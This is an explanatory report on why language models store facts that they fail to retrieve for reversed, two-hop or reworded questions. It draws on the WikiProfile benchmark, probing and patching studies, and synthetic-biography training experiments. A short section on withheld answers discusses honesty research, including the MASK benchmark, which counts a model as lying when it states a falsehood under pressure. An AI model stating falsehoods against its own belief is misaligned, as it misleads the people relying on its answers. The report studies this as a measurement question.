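# Knowledge that language models store but cannot retrieve under some forms of question

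## Storing a fact and being able to answer with it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and it learns many facts about the world in the process. It can reproduce a fact when the prompt resembles the text it learned from, but still get the same fact wrong when the question reverses the relation, is in another language, or also requires a second fact. Research on these failures concerns the gap between what a model stores and what it can retrieve for a given question.

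Suppose a model's training text contains, in a few places, the sentence "Maren Tolvik designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse", always with Tolvik named first, and elsewhere the sentence "The Skarnholm Lighthouse stands on the island of Brannoy". All three names are invented, so a model could hardly work out either sentence from general knowledge. Here are five ways to ask about Tolvik.

| Query form | Prompt | Correct answer |
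|---|---|---|
| Completion | Maren Tolvik designed the … | Skarnholm Lighthouse |
| Direct question | Which lighthouse did Maren Tolvik design? | Skarnholm Lighthouse |
| Reverse question | Who designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse? | Maren Tolvik |
| Multiple choice | Who designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse: Piotr Zaleski, Maren Tolvik, Joan Ferrer or Tom Adeyemi? | Maren Tolvik |
| Two-hop question | On which island is the lighthouse that Maren Tolvik designed? | Brannoy |

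A direct question asks for the entity named second in the training text, and a reverse question asks for the one named first.

A model can get the completion and the direct question right but name the wrong architect when asked who designed the lighthouse, a failure known as the reversal curse. The same model may still pick Tolvik from the list of four. That would be recognition without recall, where recall means producing the answer with no text or options to choose from. A model may also say correctly which lighthouse Tolvik designed and where the Skarnholm Lighthouse stands, yet fail the two-hop question, which needs both facts and doesn't name the lighthouse, the bridge entity between them. It can even get the completion right and the direct question wrong, since only the completion repeats the wording of the training sentence.

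### Next-token training

Part of the explanation lies in how developers train these models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Tolvik" might split into "Tol" and "vik". The model computes its predictions using weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. The weights store everything the model knows apart from the text it is given.

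Pretraining is the first stage, on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have got a higher one. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game of Claude Shannon's in which a player guesses a hidden text from left to right and hears the right answer after every miss. For a text of $D$ tokens, training tries to raise the sum

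$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{D} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term stands for one guess. Models differ in size and training data, but according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) this way of training has stayed much the same across most major ones.

Now take the sentence about Tolvik, and write $A$ for the architect's name and $B$ for the lighthouse. Leaving out the words between them, training raises $\log p(A) + \log p(B \mid A)$. The reverse question needs $p(A \mid B)$, and that term appears nowhere in the sum. In probability theory the omission would do no harm, because Bayes' rule supplies the missing quantity:

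$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

If the lighthouse appeared in no other kind of sentence, this probability would be close to 1. But a network does not do that calculation when it receives a question. It runs the prompt through its weights, and training never adjusted those weights on a prompt that names the lighthouse and requires the architect as the answer. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues argue more generally in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) that a model can give high probability to a text in the order it trained on and low probability to the same content in another order. In their example, a model could memorize a list of football players in which each name comes before the player's statistics, and still invent names when asked for players of a certain nationality and position.

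Language models are trained to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that they can answer questions because the web contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a likely continuation of a question. Developers then strengthen this tendency by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. These may be questions with example answers, or documents whose contents the model should learn, such as a hospital's guidelines. A model may therefore learn how to answer "who designed" questions from thousands of examples about other buildings, and learn about the Skarnholm Lighthouse from one sentence that is not a question. To answer correctly who designed the lighthouse, it must combine the two. Facts about famous buildings rarely show whether a model can do this, because they appear on the web in many orders and wordings, so a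 fact that appears in only one form in the training text is a better test.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more broadly. "Plato taught Aristotle" answers "Who did Plato teach?" in the order of the sentence, and it also implies the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?". The paper calls the first kind of information explicit and the second latent. It argues that training on the explicit use does not generally prepare a model for the latent one, even when the model has learned from other examples how to answer questions of the second kind. It counts two-hop questions and questions in other languages as further cases. The claim concerns facts that a model must recall from its weights. If the sentence about Plato is in the prompt, the model can readily answer both questions.

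### Layers and hidden states

Between prompt and prediction, the network passes every token through a stack of layers, each of which performs one round of computation. After each layer every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the network has computed at that point in the text. In the prompt "Maren Tolvik designed the", the token "vik" has one hidden state after layer 1, another after layer 2, and so on to the top, where the hidden state of the last token gives the probabilities for the next word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as an addition. In slightly simplified form,

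$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The new hidden state is the old one plus two contributions, one from attention and one from the MLP. Attention brings in information from other tokens, or only from earlier tokens in a left-to-right model. The MLP is a small network that transforms the information already present at each token separately. Researchers often trace the retrieval of facts to the MLP.

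A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but it computes new hidden states for each one, so retrieval can fail in several places. The weights may link Tolvik to her lighthouse, but a particular question may never trigger the computation that brings the lighthouse into the hidden states. Or the lighthouse may appear there too late, with too few layers left to look up its island. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these failures occurred, or whether the model never learned the fact.

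### Why a wrong answer does not show ignorance

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. (The answer is Oasis.) The model's weights may hold nothing about the gig, or the model might have answered correctly if the question had named Oasis and asked for the venue. A test that marks answers right or wrong scores both cases the same, though they call for different repairs. The first calls for a larger model or more training text, and the second for better use of what the weights already hold. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction using two terms from the psychologist Endel Tulving. An item in memory is "available" if it is stored and "accessible" if the cue at hand brings it out, so an item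 can be available without being accessible.

Another reason to distrust a single wrong answer is that models usually draw each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Xia and colleagues calculate that if a model would produce a word in 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all miss it 35% of the time, and twenty will all miss it 12% of the time. A model therefore has to fail repeatedly on a question with only one correct answer before anyone can conclude that it failed to retrieve the fact, let alone that it doesn't know it.

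### Three kinds of evidence that a fact is stored

The simplest evidence that a model stores a fact it fails to retrieve under one form of question is a correct answer under another. If a model cannot name the designer of the Skarnholm Lighthouse but completes "Maren Tolvik designed the" correctly, its weights must contain something that links the two names, because the pairing is close to impossible to guess. This report calls a fact encoded when the model can reproduce it in response to at least one prompt close to the text it trained on.

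A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model has stored a fact when the answer is easier to guess. Random choice among four names is right a quarter of the time, and a model will do better than that if Tolvik is the only Scandinavian name offered for a lighthouse with a Scandinavian name. Xia and colleagues raise the same objection to multiple-choice vocabulary tests, where a definition may point so clearly to one option that a model can choose it without having stored the word. A model that can think, meaning write text before its answer, may also work the answer out from other facts, so Calderon and colleagues leave thinking out of their formal test for encoding.

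The correct completion proves that the weights lead from Tolvik to the lighthouse, but not that they lead back. If the model fails the reverse question, one could say either that it has the fact but cannot retrieve it from that question, or that it learned only a one-way association. Much of the disagreement about the reversal curse is over which account is right, and a correct completion is consistent with both. Failure under every form of question tried does not prove that the fact is absent either.

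A second kind of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of hidden states. A researcher might run the names of a thousand architects through the model, save the hidden state of each name's last token at layer 15, and train the probe on these states to predict the country where each architect worked. If the probe does well on names it was not trained on, the hidden states carry information about the country.

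It is less certain that the model supplied that information as a fact. "Tolvik" looks Norwegian, so a probe could get the country from the spelling. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another concern, that the probe may learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for probes that label words. They give each word a random label, retrain the probe, and subtract the new accuracy from the old to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 30 points, which makes the 90% much less impressive. Simple probes usually have higher selectivity than complex ones, which can memorize more.

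A good probe result shows that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit as well established. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A poor result also proves little, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to detect.

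Researchers can test whether a model uses what a hidden state contains by patching, which means replacing one hidden state with another during a run and observing the answer. The standard example in *PatchLens* (2026) takes three runs. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one of its hidden states with one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that one vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Researchers repeat this over many layers and tokens to locate the difference.

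Suppose the model fails the two-hop question about the lighthouse. A researcher could run the words "the Skarnholm Lighthouse" through the model, copy the last token's hidden state from an early layer, and insert it into the two-hop question where the lighthouse is mentioned but not named. If the model now answers "Brannoy", its weights store the island and its later layers can retrieve it, so the original failure was in getting from Tolvik to the lighthouse. Right and wrong answers alone could not establish this. But because the researcher supplied the missing entity, the patch does not show that the failing run represented it anywhere. The choice of layer also matters, because a vector from a late layer of the first run might already contain the island, in which case the patch would supply the answer.

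Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying a component's activation from a run that succeeds into one that fails tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree. If the answer depends on two components together, restoring either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss both. If either component is enough on its own, breaking one of them changes nothing. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), an explanation based on patching one place at a time can fit every one of those measurements and still mispredict what happens when two parts of the network change together.

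Probes and patches also require access to the model's internals. When developers of commercial models keep the weights private, outside researchers can rely only on evidence from other forms of question.

### Answers that a model withholds

A model may also fail to give a fact that it could have given in answer to the same question. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a prompt can lead a model to state a falsehood, for instance by telling it to credit the lighthouse to a rival architect. Research on honesty deals with these cases. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides false answers into capability failures, where a model faithfully conveys mistaken beliefs, and dishonesty, where it does not convey its beliefs faithfully. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who is honest but wrong because he passes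 on a linesman's mistaken offside call.

Retrieval failures count as capability failures, although the comparison with the referee is imperfect. The referee had no better information, whereas the model has the right answer in its weights but cannot produce it for that question. A researcher can distinguish withholding from failed retrieval by changing one thing at a time. If the model gives the correct name in answer to the same question once the pressure or the instruction to refuse is removed, it was withholding the name. Retrieval has failed if the prompt was already neutral and the model gives the name only when the question is asked in a different form.

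Tests of honesty can obscure the difference between storing a fact and being able to answer with it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a lie when a model's statement under pressure differs from its belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief differs from the truth. It measures belief with a separate prompt, so it records whatever the model can retrieve for that prompt. If the prompt asks who designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse, the benchmark may record a model as mistaken even though the model can complete the training sentence perfectly.

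## Measuring stored facts that questions fail to retrieve

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 language models on WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested each fact in ten ways and compared the results to distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but could not retrieve. The strongest models had stored nearly all of the facts, but without thinking first, they could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them.

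### Ten tasks for each fact

A fact in WikiProfile is a statement that links two entities in a Wikipedia text. The first entity is the subject and the second is the object. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. Love and Money appears first on the page, so the band is the subject and Paterson is the object.

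| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the page, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | The start of the page, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question (two phrasings) | A question that names Love and Money and asks for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two phrasings) | A question that names Paterson and asks for the band | Love and Money |
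| Multiple choice (four versions) | Each direct or reverse question with four options | As above |

The completion and the contextual question test whether the model has encoded the fact. Both supply the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining. The contextual question is included because a model trained to answer users may continue an unfinished sentence sensibly without stating the fact. Each direct and reverse question has two phrasings, one close to the page's wording and one that sounds like something a user would type.

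The researchers built the benchmark by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, in many steps. The model first picked out 33,709 entities as possible answers from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. It then rejected those that a reader could guess. For example, "South Africa" is a poor answer to ask for after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", because a reader can supply it without knowing anything about the airline. About 36% of the entities remained. The pipeline later answered every question using Google Search and dropped a fact if any of its questions was vague or had several answers. Finally, the researchers checked by hand the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as flawed.

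### From answers to profiles

Each model performs every task eight times, and a grading prompt labels each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other. The last label covers refusals and answers too vague to judge. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four refusals therefore give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5.

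Let $E_f$ be the two tasks that include the source text for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four open questions, two direct and two reverse. The definitions are then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > 0.5,$$
$$f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > 0.5.$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one out of two times, and as known only if it passes four out of four. The models do the encoding tasks without thinking, and answer the open questions once without thinking and once with it. The multiple-choice versions measure recognition and don't count toward the definitions.

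The following grades for the Love and Money fact are invented for illustration. When asked to complete the page, a model gives Paterson's name in five of eight answers, a wrong name in one and something ungradable in two. Ungradable answers are excluded, so its grade is 0.83. On the contextual question it gets three of eight right, or 0.38. A grade above 0.5 on either question is enough for the fact to count as encoded, so this one does. Without thinking, the model scores 0.88 and 0.75 on the direct questions and 0.63 on the first reverse question, but exactly 0.5 on the second. Because that is not above the threshold, the fact does not count as known. With thinking, the model scores above 0.5 on all four questions. The fact's profile for this model is therefore recall with thinking, one of five profiles that the framework defines.

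| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The fourth profile covers facts that the model infers from other facts or guesses correctly. It may also include some facts that the model had stored but failed to reproduce in the encoding tasks. In a sixth combination, the model knows a fact without thinking even though it has not encoded it. Calderon and colleagues found this for fewer than 0.5% of facts, attribute it to noise and leave it out.

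### How much the models encode and recall

The 13 models are Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, and four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Eight of them appear below, with the percentage of facts in each profile.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
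|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

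Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. The second and third columns add up to the share of facts that a model has encoded but cannot recall directly, which is 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but the 26–34% in its results section is correct.) With thinking, 11% and 12% of facts are still encoded but cannot be recalled. Of the facts that the models do not know even with thinking, 72% are recall failures for GPT-5.2 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

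Within the Gemma family, encoding failures fall from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. Their table supports a milder claim, because access also improved with size. As a share of the facts each model has encoded, direct recall climbs from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24%, 37% and then 47% as size increases, even though the facts that only the larger models store are presumably the harder ones. Recall failures rise partly because larger models have more stored facts that they could fail to recall.

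### Rare facts

Researchers have usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to a failure to store the fact, either because the model had too little capacity or because it saw the fact too rarely. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 77.8% of the encoded popular facts but 52.9% of the encoded rare ones. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.5 percentage points in encoding and 21.4 in recall. GPT-5 therefore lacks about nine of every hundred rare facts, and it stores but cannot directly recall about 43.

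Rarity still matters considerably for storage, though. Encoding rates near 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points, but GPT-5 is about six times as likely to lack a rare fact as a popular one. It is only about twice as likely to fail to recall a stored fact if that fact is rare. The pattern also weakens in smaller models. In Gemma 3 27B the two gaps are almost equal, at 23 and 24 points, and in the 12B model the encoding gap is larger.

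*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) defends the older explanation with data from 38 models asked about scholarly references. Their recall quality follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of the model's parameter count and the topic's frequency in training data. The paper interprets this as compression of unevenly distributed knowledge into limited space. But a curve fitted to answers cannot by itself show whether a reference was never stored or was stored too weakly to retrieve, so both findings can hold. They also concern different kinds of rarity. Even the least-viewed subject in WikiProfile has its own Wikipedia page, and the benchmark deliberately uses facts that models are likely to have encoded. The figures of 95–98% are therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only in a few obscure documents.

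### Direct and reverse questions

GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83.0% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74.0%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 86.9% and 81.2%. Reverse questions were harder for every model, though the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 1.5 percentage points.

With four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, passed the direct questions for 86.0% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 90.7%. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

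That inference is open to two objections. First, when "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can recall the band's bassist and check that he matches the Paterson in the question. This is the direction in which it learned the fact, so it can succeed without any link from Paterson to the band. Second, the options may differ in difficulty. The wrong options for the direct question include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were founders of the band. Those for the reverse question include Friends Again, which the question rules out by naming it as the earlier band. GPT-4.1 passed the direct questions slightly less often with options than without (85.1% against 85.9%), which suggests that some of the wrong options for direct questions are very misleading. The comparison does show that models can often confirm a pairing that they cannot produce from the reverse question.

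Phrasing had no detectable effect on success rates. The researchers compared the two phrasings in 104 tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and no difference was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Because the tests compare overall success rates, they would not detect a case where one phrasing worked for some facts and the other worked for an equal number of different facts. A single model wrote all the questions, and wrote them to be clear, so the result does not extend to awkward or unusual wordings.

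### What thinking recovers

With thinking, the Gemini and GPT-5 models, which developers trained to think, retrieved between about 42% and 64% of the facts that they had encoded but could not retrieve without thinking. The rate was about 34% for GPT-4.1, which the researchers had to prompt to write out its reasoning, and 21% or less for the Gemma models. Among facts that a model had not encoded, thinking helped the Gemini and GPT-5 models with 4–19%. Some of the rates for unencoded facts are based on very few cases, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts.

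Thinking helps most with the questions that models most often get wrong without it. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, but a gap of 12.5 points remained. Calderon and colleagues interpret the difference in gains between encoded and unencoded facts as a sign that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. They acknowledge that reasoning from other facts could explain part of this difference, because a model that lacks one fact about a subject may also lack the facts needed to infer it.

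### How the definitions affect the gap

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four of another set, so the definitions would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge even if question form made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task about any fact, independently of its other results. It would encode a fact with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ and know it with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Its results on WikiProfile would be much like GPT-5's.

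Real results are not independent in this way. A model trained on no text about the band Love and Money will probably fail every task about it, and if a model always passed either all the tasks for a fact or none, the two definitions would give identical rates. The true effect lies somewhere between this case and full independence. Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately, because they held that one correct reproduction is enough to show that a model stores a fact, while knowledge of the fact should not depend on how someone asks. That is a reasonable definition of knowledge, but it means that the size of the gap depends partly on how many questions the test includes.

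The figures for each direction allow a rough correction. GPT-5 fails at least one of the four questions for 35% of the facts it has encoded, but it fails at least one of the two direct questions, which follow the direction of the source text, for 17%. For Gemini 3 Pro the shares are 26% and 13%. About half of the headline gap disappears if only direct questions count. The rest reflects a real failure to retrieve, although it is still somewhat inflated because a fact counts as retrieved only if the model passes both direct questions.

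The other half are facts that the model gets wrong only when the question is reversed. It is still an open question whether the reversal curse reflects recall failures or one-way associations, and WikiProfile can't be used to answer it because it doesn't test encoding in the reverse direction. The researchers did not write contextual versions of the reverse questions because the source text usually contains the answer, which is often the page title.

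The encoding tasks and the direct questions share an answer, so the choice of encoded facts could bias the comparison between directions. They did check for this, and reverse questions remained harder both when the comparison included every fact, encoded or not, and when it was limited to answers of the same type, such as people or places.

### Whether the source text gives the answer away

The encoding tasks supply at least 30 words of the original page, and a model might use them to work out an answer it never stored. For example, the opening of the Love and Money page mentions Glasgow, 1985 and three other musicians. A model that knew Paterson as a Glasgow bassist of that period could guess his name without having learned who founded the band.

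Several features of the benchmark limit guessing. The pipeline rejected guessable answers, the models could not think during the encoding tasks, and they had to produce the name without being given options. The smallest Gemma model is a partial control. It saw the same text and passed for only 14% of facts, so the context does not simply contain the answers. But stronger models are better at guessing as well as at remembering, so a weak model's low score does not show how much guessing contributes to a stronger model's score of 98%. A better control would use the same two tasks on pages about events after a model's training ended, where the model could only answer correctly by inference.

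The extra text also affects how to interpret the recall gap, because a short question both takes a different form from a paragraph and gives the model fewer cues. Some of the facts that models encode but do not know may need more context rather than a different form of question, and the design does not separate these two possibilities.

Other choices affect the results less. Raising the threshold as high as 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be correct, increased GPT-5's encoding failures from 4% to about 8% and made recall failures more common. When the researchers regraded 4,160 answers with GPT-5, it agreed with the original grader on 98.2% of them, which eases the concern about using a Gemini model both to write the questions and to grade the answers. With eight answers per question, the sampling error in the overall pass rates stayed below about half a percentage point in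 either direction.

### Later measurements

All 13 models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Calderon and colleagues added no new models when they summarized the work in August 2026. Extrapolating the results to later models isn't safe, because newer models in the same line did not always do better. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer facts than GPT-5, and without thinking, GPT-4.1 recalled more than either.

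*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests more recent models, of which Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, ranked first. Its 1,094 questions are about obscure facts with more than one documented answer. The three strongest models nearly always gave at least one verified answer but often left others out. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every answer for 5% of questions on average, while the best open-weight model with over a trillion parameters did so for 52%. Newer models still recall answers incompletely, though they may never have stored some of the answers they omit.

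*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea differently, by starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. Across 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The count excludes one-token answers, which the cue would give away completely. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit depends on the cue being correct. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected was between 40% and 50% at every size, except in the three weakest models.

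The cue helps the model guess the answer as well as recall it. "Bobby" rules out most bassists, and a model might complete the name from general familiarity with Scottish musicians. Sok and colleagues therefore call such errors "cue-recoverable" and do not take a corrected answer alone as proof that the model had stored the fact. They found that the models could also correct most of these errors by reasoning, without the cue. The cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right answer's first token was already the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when that token ranked below the thousandth. In many cases the model had rated the right answer only slightly below a wrong one.

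WikiProfile's threshold hides such near misses, because a model that names Paterson in three answers out of eight fails the question just like one that never names him. The difference affects whether training can improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, here rewarding a model for its own occasional correct answers, can turn rare successes into reliable direct recall without teaching the model new facts. If the model never produces the correct answer, there is nothing to reward.

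## How training text decides whether a fact can be extracted

WikiProfile shows that models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored, but it gives little insight into why, because outsiders do not know how each fact appeared in the training text of Gemini or GPT-5. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the training text themselves. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, and the models memorized the text almost perfectly. Depending on how the sentences were worded and ordered, a model could then answer almost none or almost all of the questions about these people.

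### One biography or five

The 100,000 people each have a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program drew the first five independently at random, and the employer determines the sixth. In the basic data, each person has one six-sentence biography, which always gives the attributes in that order. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied at MIT, majored in communications, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her name appears only at the start, and the later sentences use "she".

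The experiment has three steps.

1. Pretrain a model from scratch on everyone's biographies. The main model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, went through the basic data about 540 times. By the end it predicted the attributes in the biographies with well over 99% accuracy.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
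3. Ask the same six questions about each person in the other half, and count only exact answers as correct.

In step 2, the model was given 300,000 examples of how to answer. In step 3, it had to answer the same kinds of questions about other people whose biographies it had already memorized, and it got only 9.7% right. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the data, as did every fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

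They then changed the pretraining text and left the facts alone.

| Pretraining text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five reworded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five shuffled copies of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five biographies, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, with the questions from step 2 mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

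Restating facts in this way is called augmentation. Here it did not increase how often the model saw each person, because pretraining lasted 80,000 steps with or without it. The model saw each biography about 540 times when a person had one, and about 108 times when a person had five.

The 9.7% is an average over six attributes, and accuracy was much higher for birth dates than for the rest. With one fixed-order biography per person, the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about birth dates and an average of about 5% for the other five attributes. In these biographies, the birth date is the only attribute that comes straight after the name for everyone. When the sentences are shuffled, no attribute has that position for everyone, which probably explains why accuracy was even lower with a single shuffled biography.

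The last row of the table comes from mixed training, in which the model sees questions about half of the people during pretraining instead of afterwards. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one fixed-order biography. The learning curves show that the model first learned the answers for the people whose questions it saw, and then those people's biographies. Only later did it learn the other biographies and begin to answer questions about them. However, questions made up 80% of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

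### What the model links a fact to

Consider what the model has read by the time it must predict Anya's employer. The text so far contains her name, but also her birth date, birth city, university and major. Training therefore raises

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major}),$$

whereas the question about her employer requires

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name}).$$

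The model can learn to predict a person's employer from the earlier details in a biography without learning to predict it from the name alone. There are about 13 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so the two together identify almost anyone among 100,000 people. Nothing in the training favors using the name to predict the employer "Meta Platforms" over using the birth date "October 2, 1996" and the birth city "Princeton".

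To find out which basis the models used, Allen-Zhu and Li trained position probes to predict attributes that a biography had not yet given. The probes read the last layer's hidden states at six points, each just before one of the attributes. In the model trained on fixed-order biographies, the probe for the employer's first token was right about 2% of the time or less before the employer sentence, but 99.5% of the time just before the employer's name. Accuracy for the first token of the employer's city also rose as the biography progressed, from 13% just before the major, about the same as guessing, to 69% just before the employer's name.

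In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe found the employer 99.9% of the time at the first point, where the model has read little more than the name. This model had linked Meta Platforms to Anya, while the first model had linked it to the text that comes before the company's name.

A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, but several other results support this one. Allen-Zhu and Li also let the probe make small adjustments inside the network, which made no significant difference. A second kind of probe reads the hidden state after the model has seen only a person's name, and its accuracy across the datasets correlated closely with the question-answering scores. Fine-tuning, which can change far more of the network than a probe can, also failed to recover the facts.

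The intermediate datasets show that the name has to be close to the attribute. With five reworded biographies in a fixed order, the probe still found the employer only 5.5% of the time at the first point. When Allen-Zhu and Li kept the fixed order but repeated the full name in every sentence, the figure rose to 98.1%. Mixed training probably works for a similar reason, since a question about Anya identifies her only by name.

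The problem also appeared in a model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, instead of reading from left to right. The model did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with the other attributes. They explain that in a birthplace such as "Bellevue, WA", each part is easier to predict from the other than from the person's name.

Not every fact needs its own varied text. With five random sentence orders per person, the employer sentence comes first at least once with probability $1 - (5/6)^5$, or about 60%. So for about 40% of people the model never saw the employer straight after the name, but it still answered 96.6% of all questions correctly. It must have learned to link attributes to names from the text about some people, and then applied this to others.

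Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding a second group of 100,000 people, who stood in for celebrities described on many websites. Each celebrity had five reworded and shuffled biographies, while each of the original people had one shuffled biography. The fine-tuning questions covered only the celebrities, yet accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Their biographies had not changed and now made up only a sixth of the training text. When Llama, a language model from Meta, wrote more natural biographies for both groups, accuracy on the original people rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Text from Wikipedia and books did not help in the same way, and the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats. A model trained on web text presumably links obscure people to their attributes partly because it has read many varied texts about famous people.

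In all five shuffled biographies, the person's name still comes before the attributes, so this kind of augmentation does not provide the attribute-first text needed for answering reverse questions.

### Rewriting real documents

In practice, developers usually start with a model already trained on much of the web and want to add the contents of some documents. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the texts. Before the training it answered 39.5% correctly, and further training on the texts themselves lowered its score slightly.

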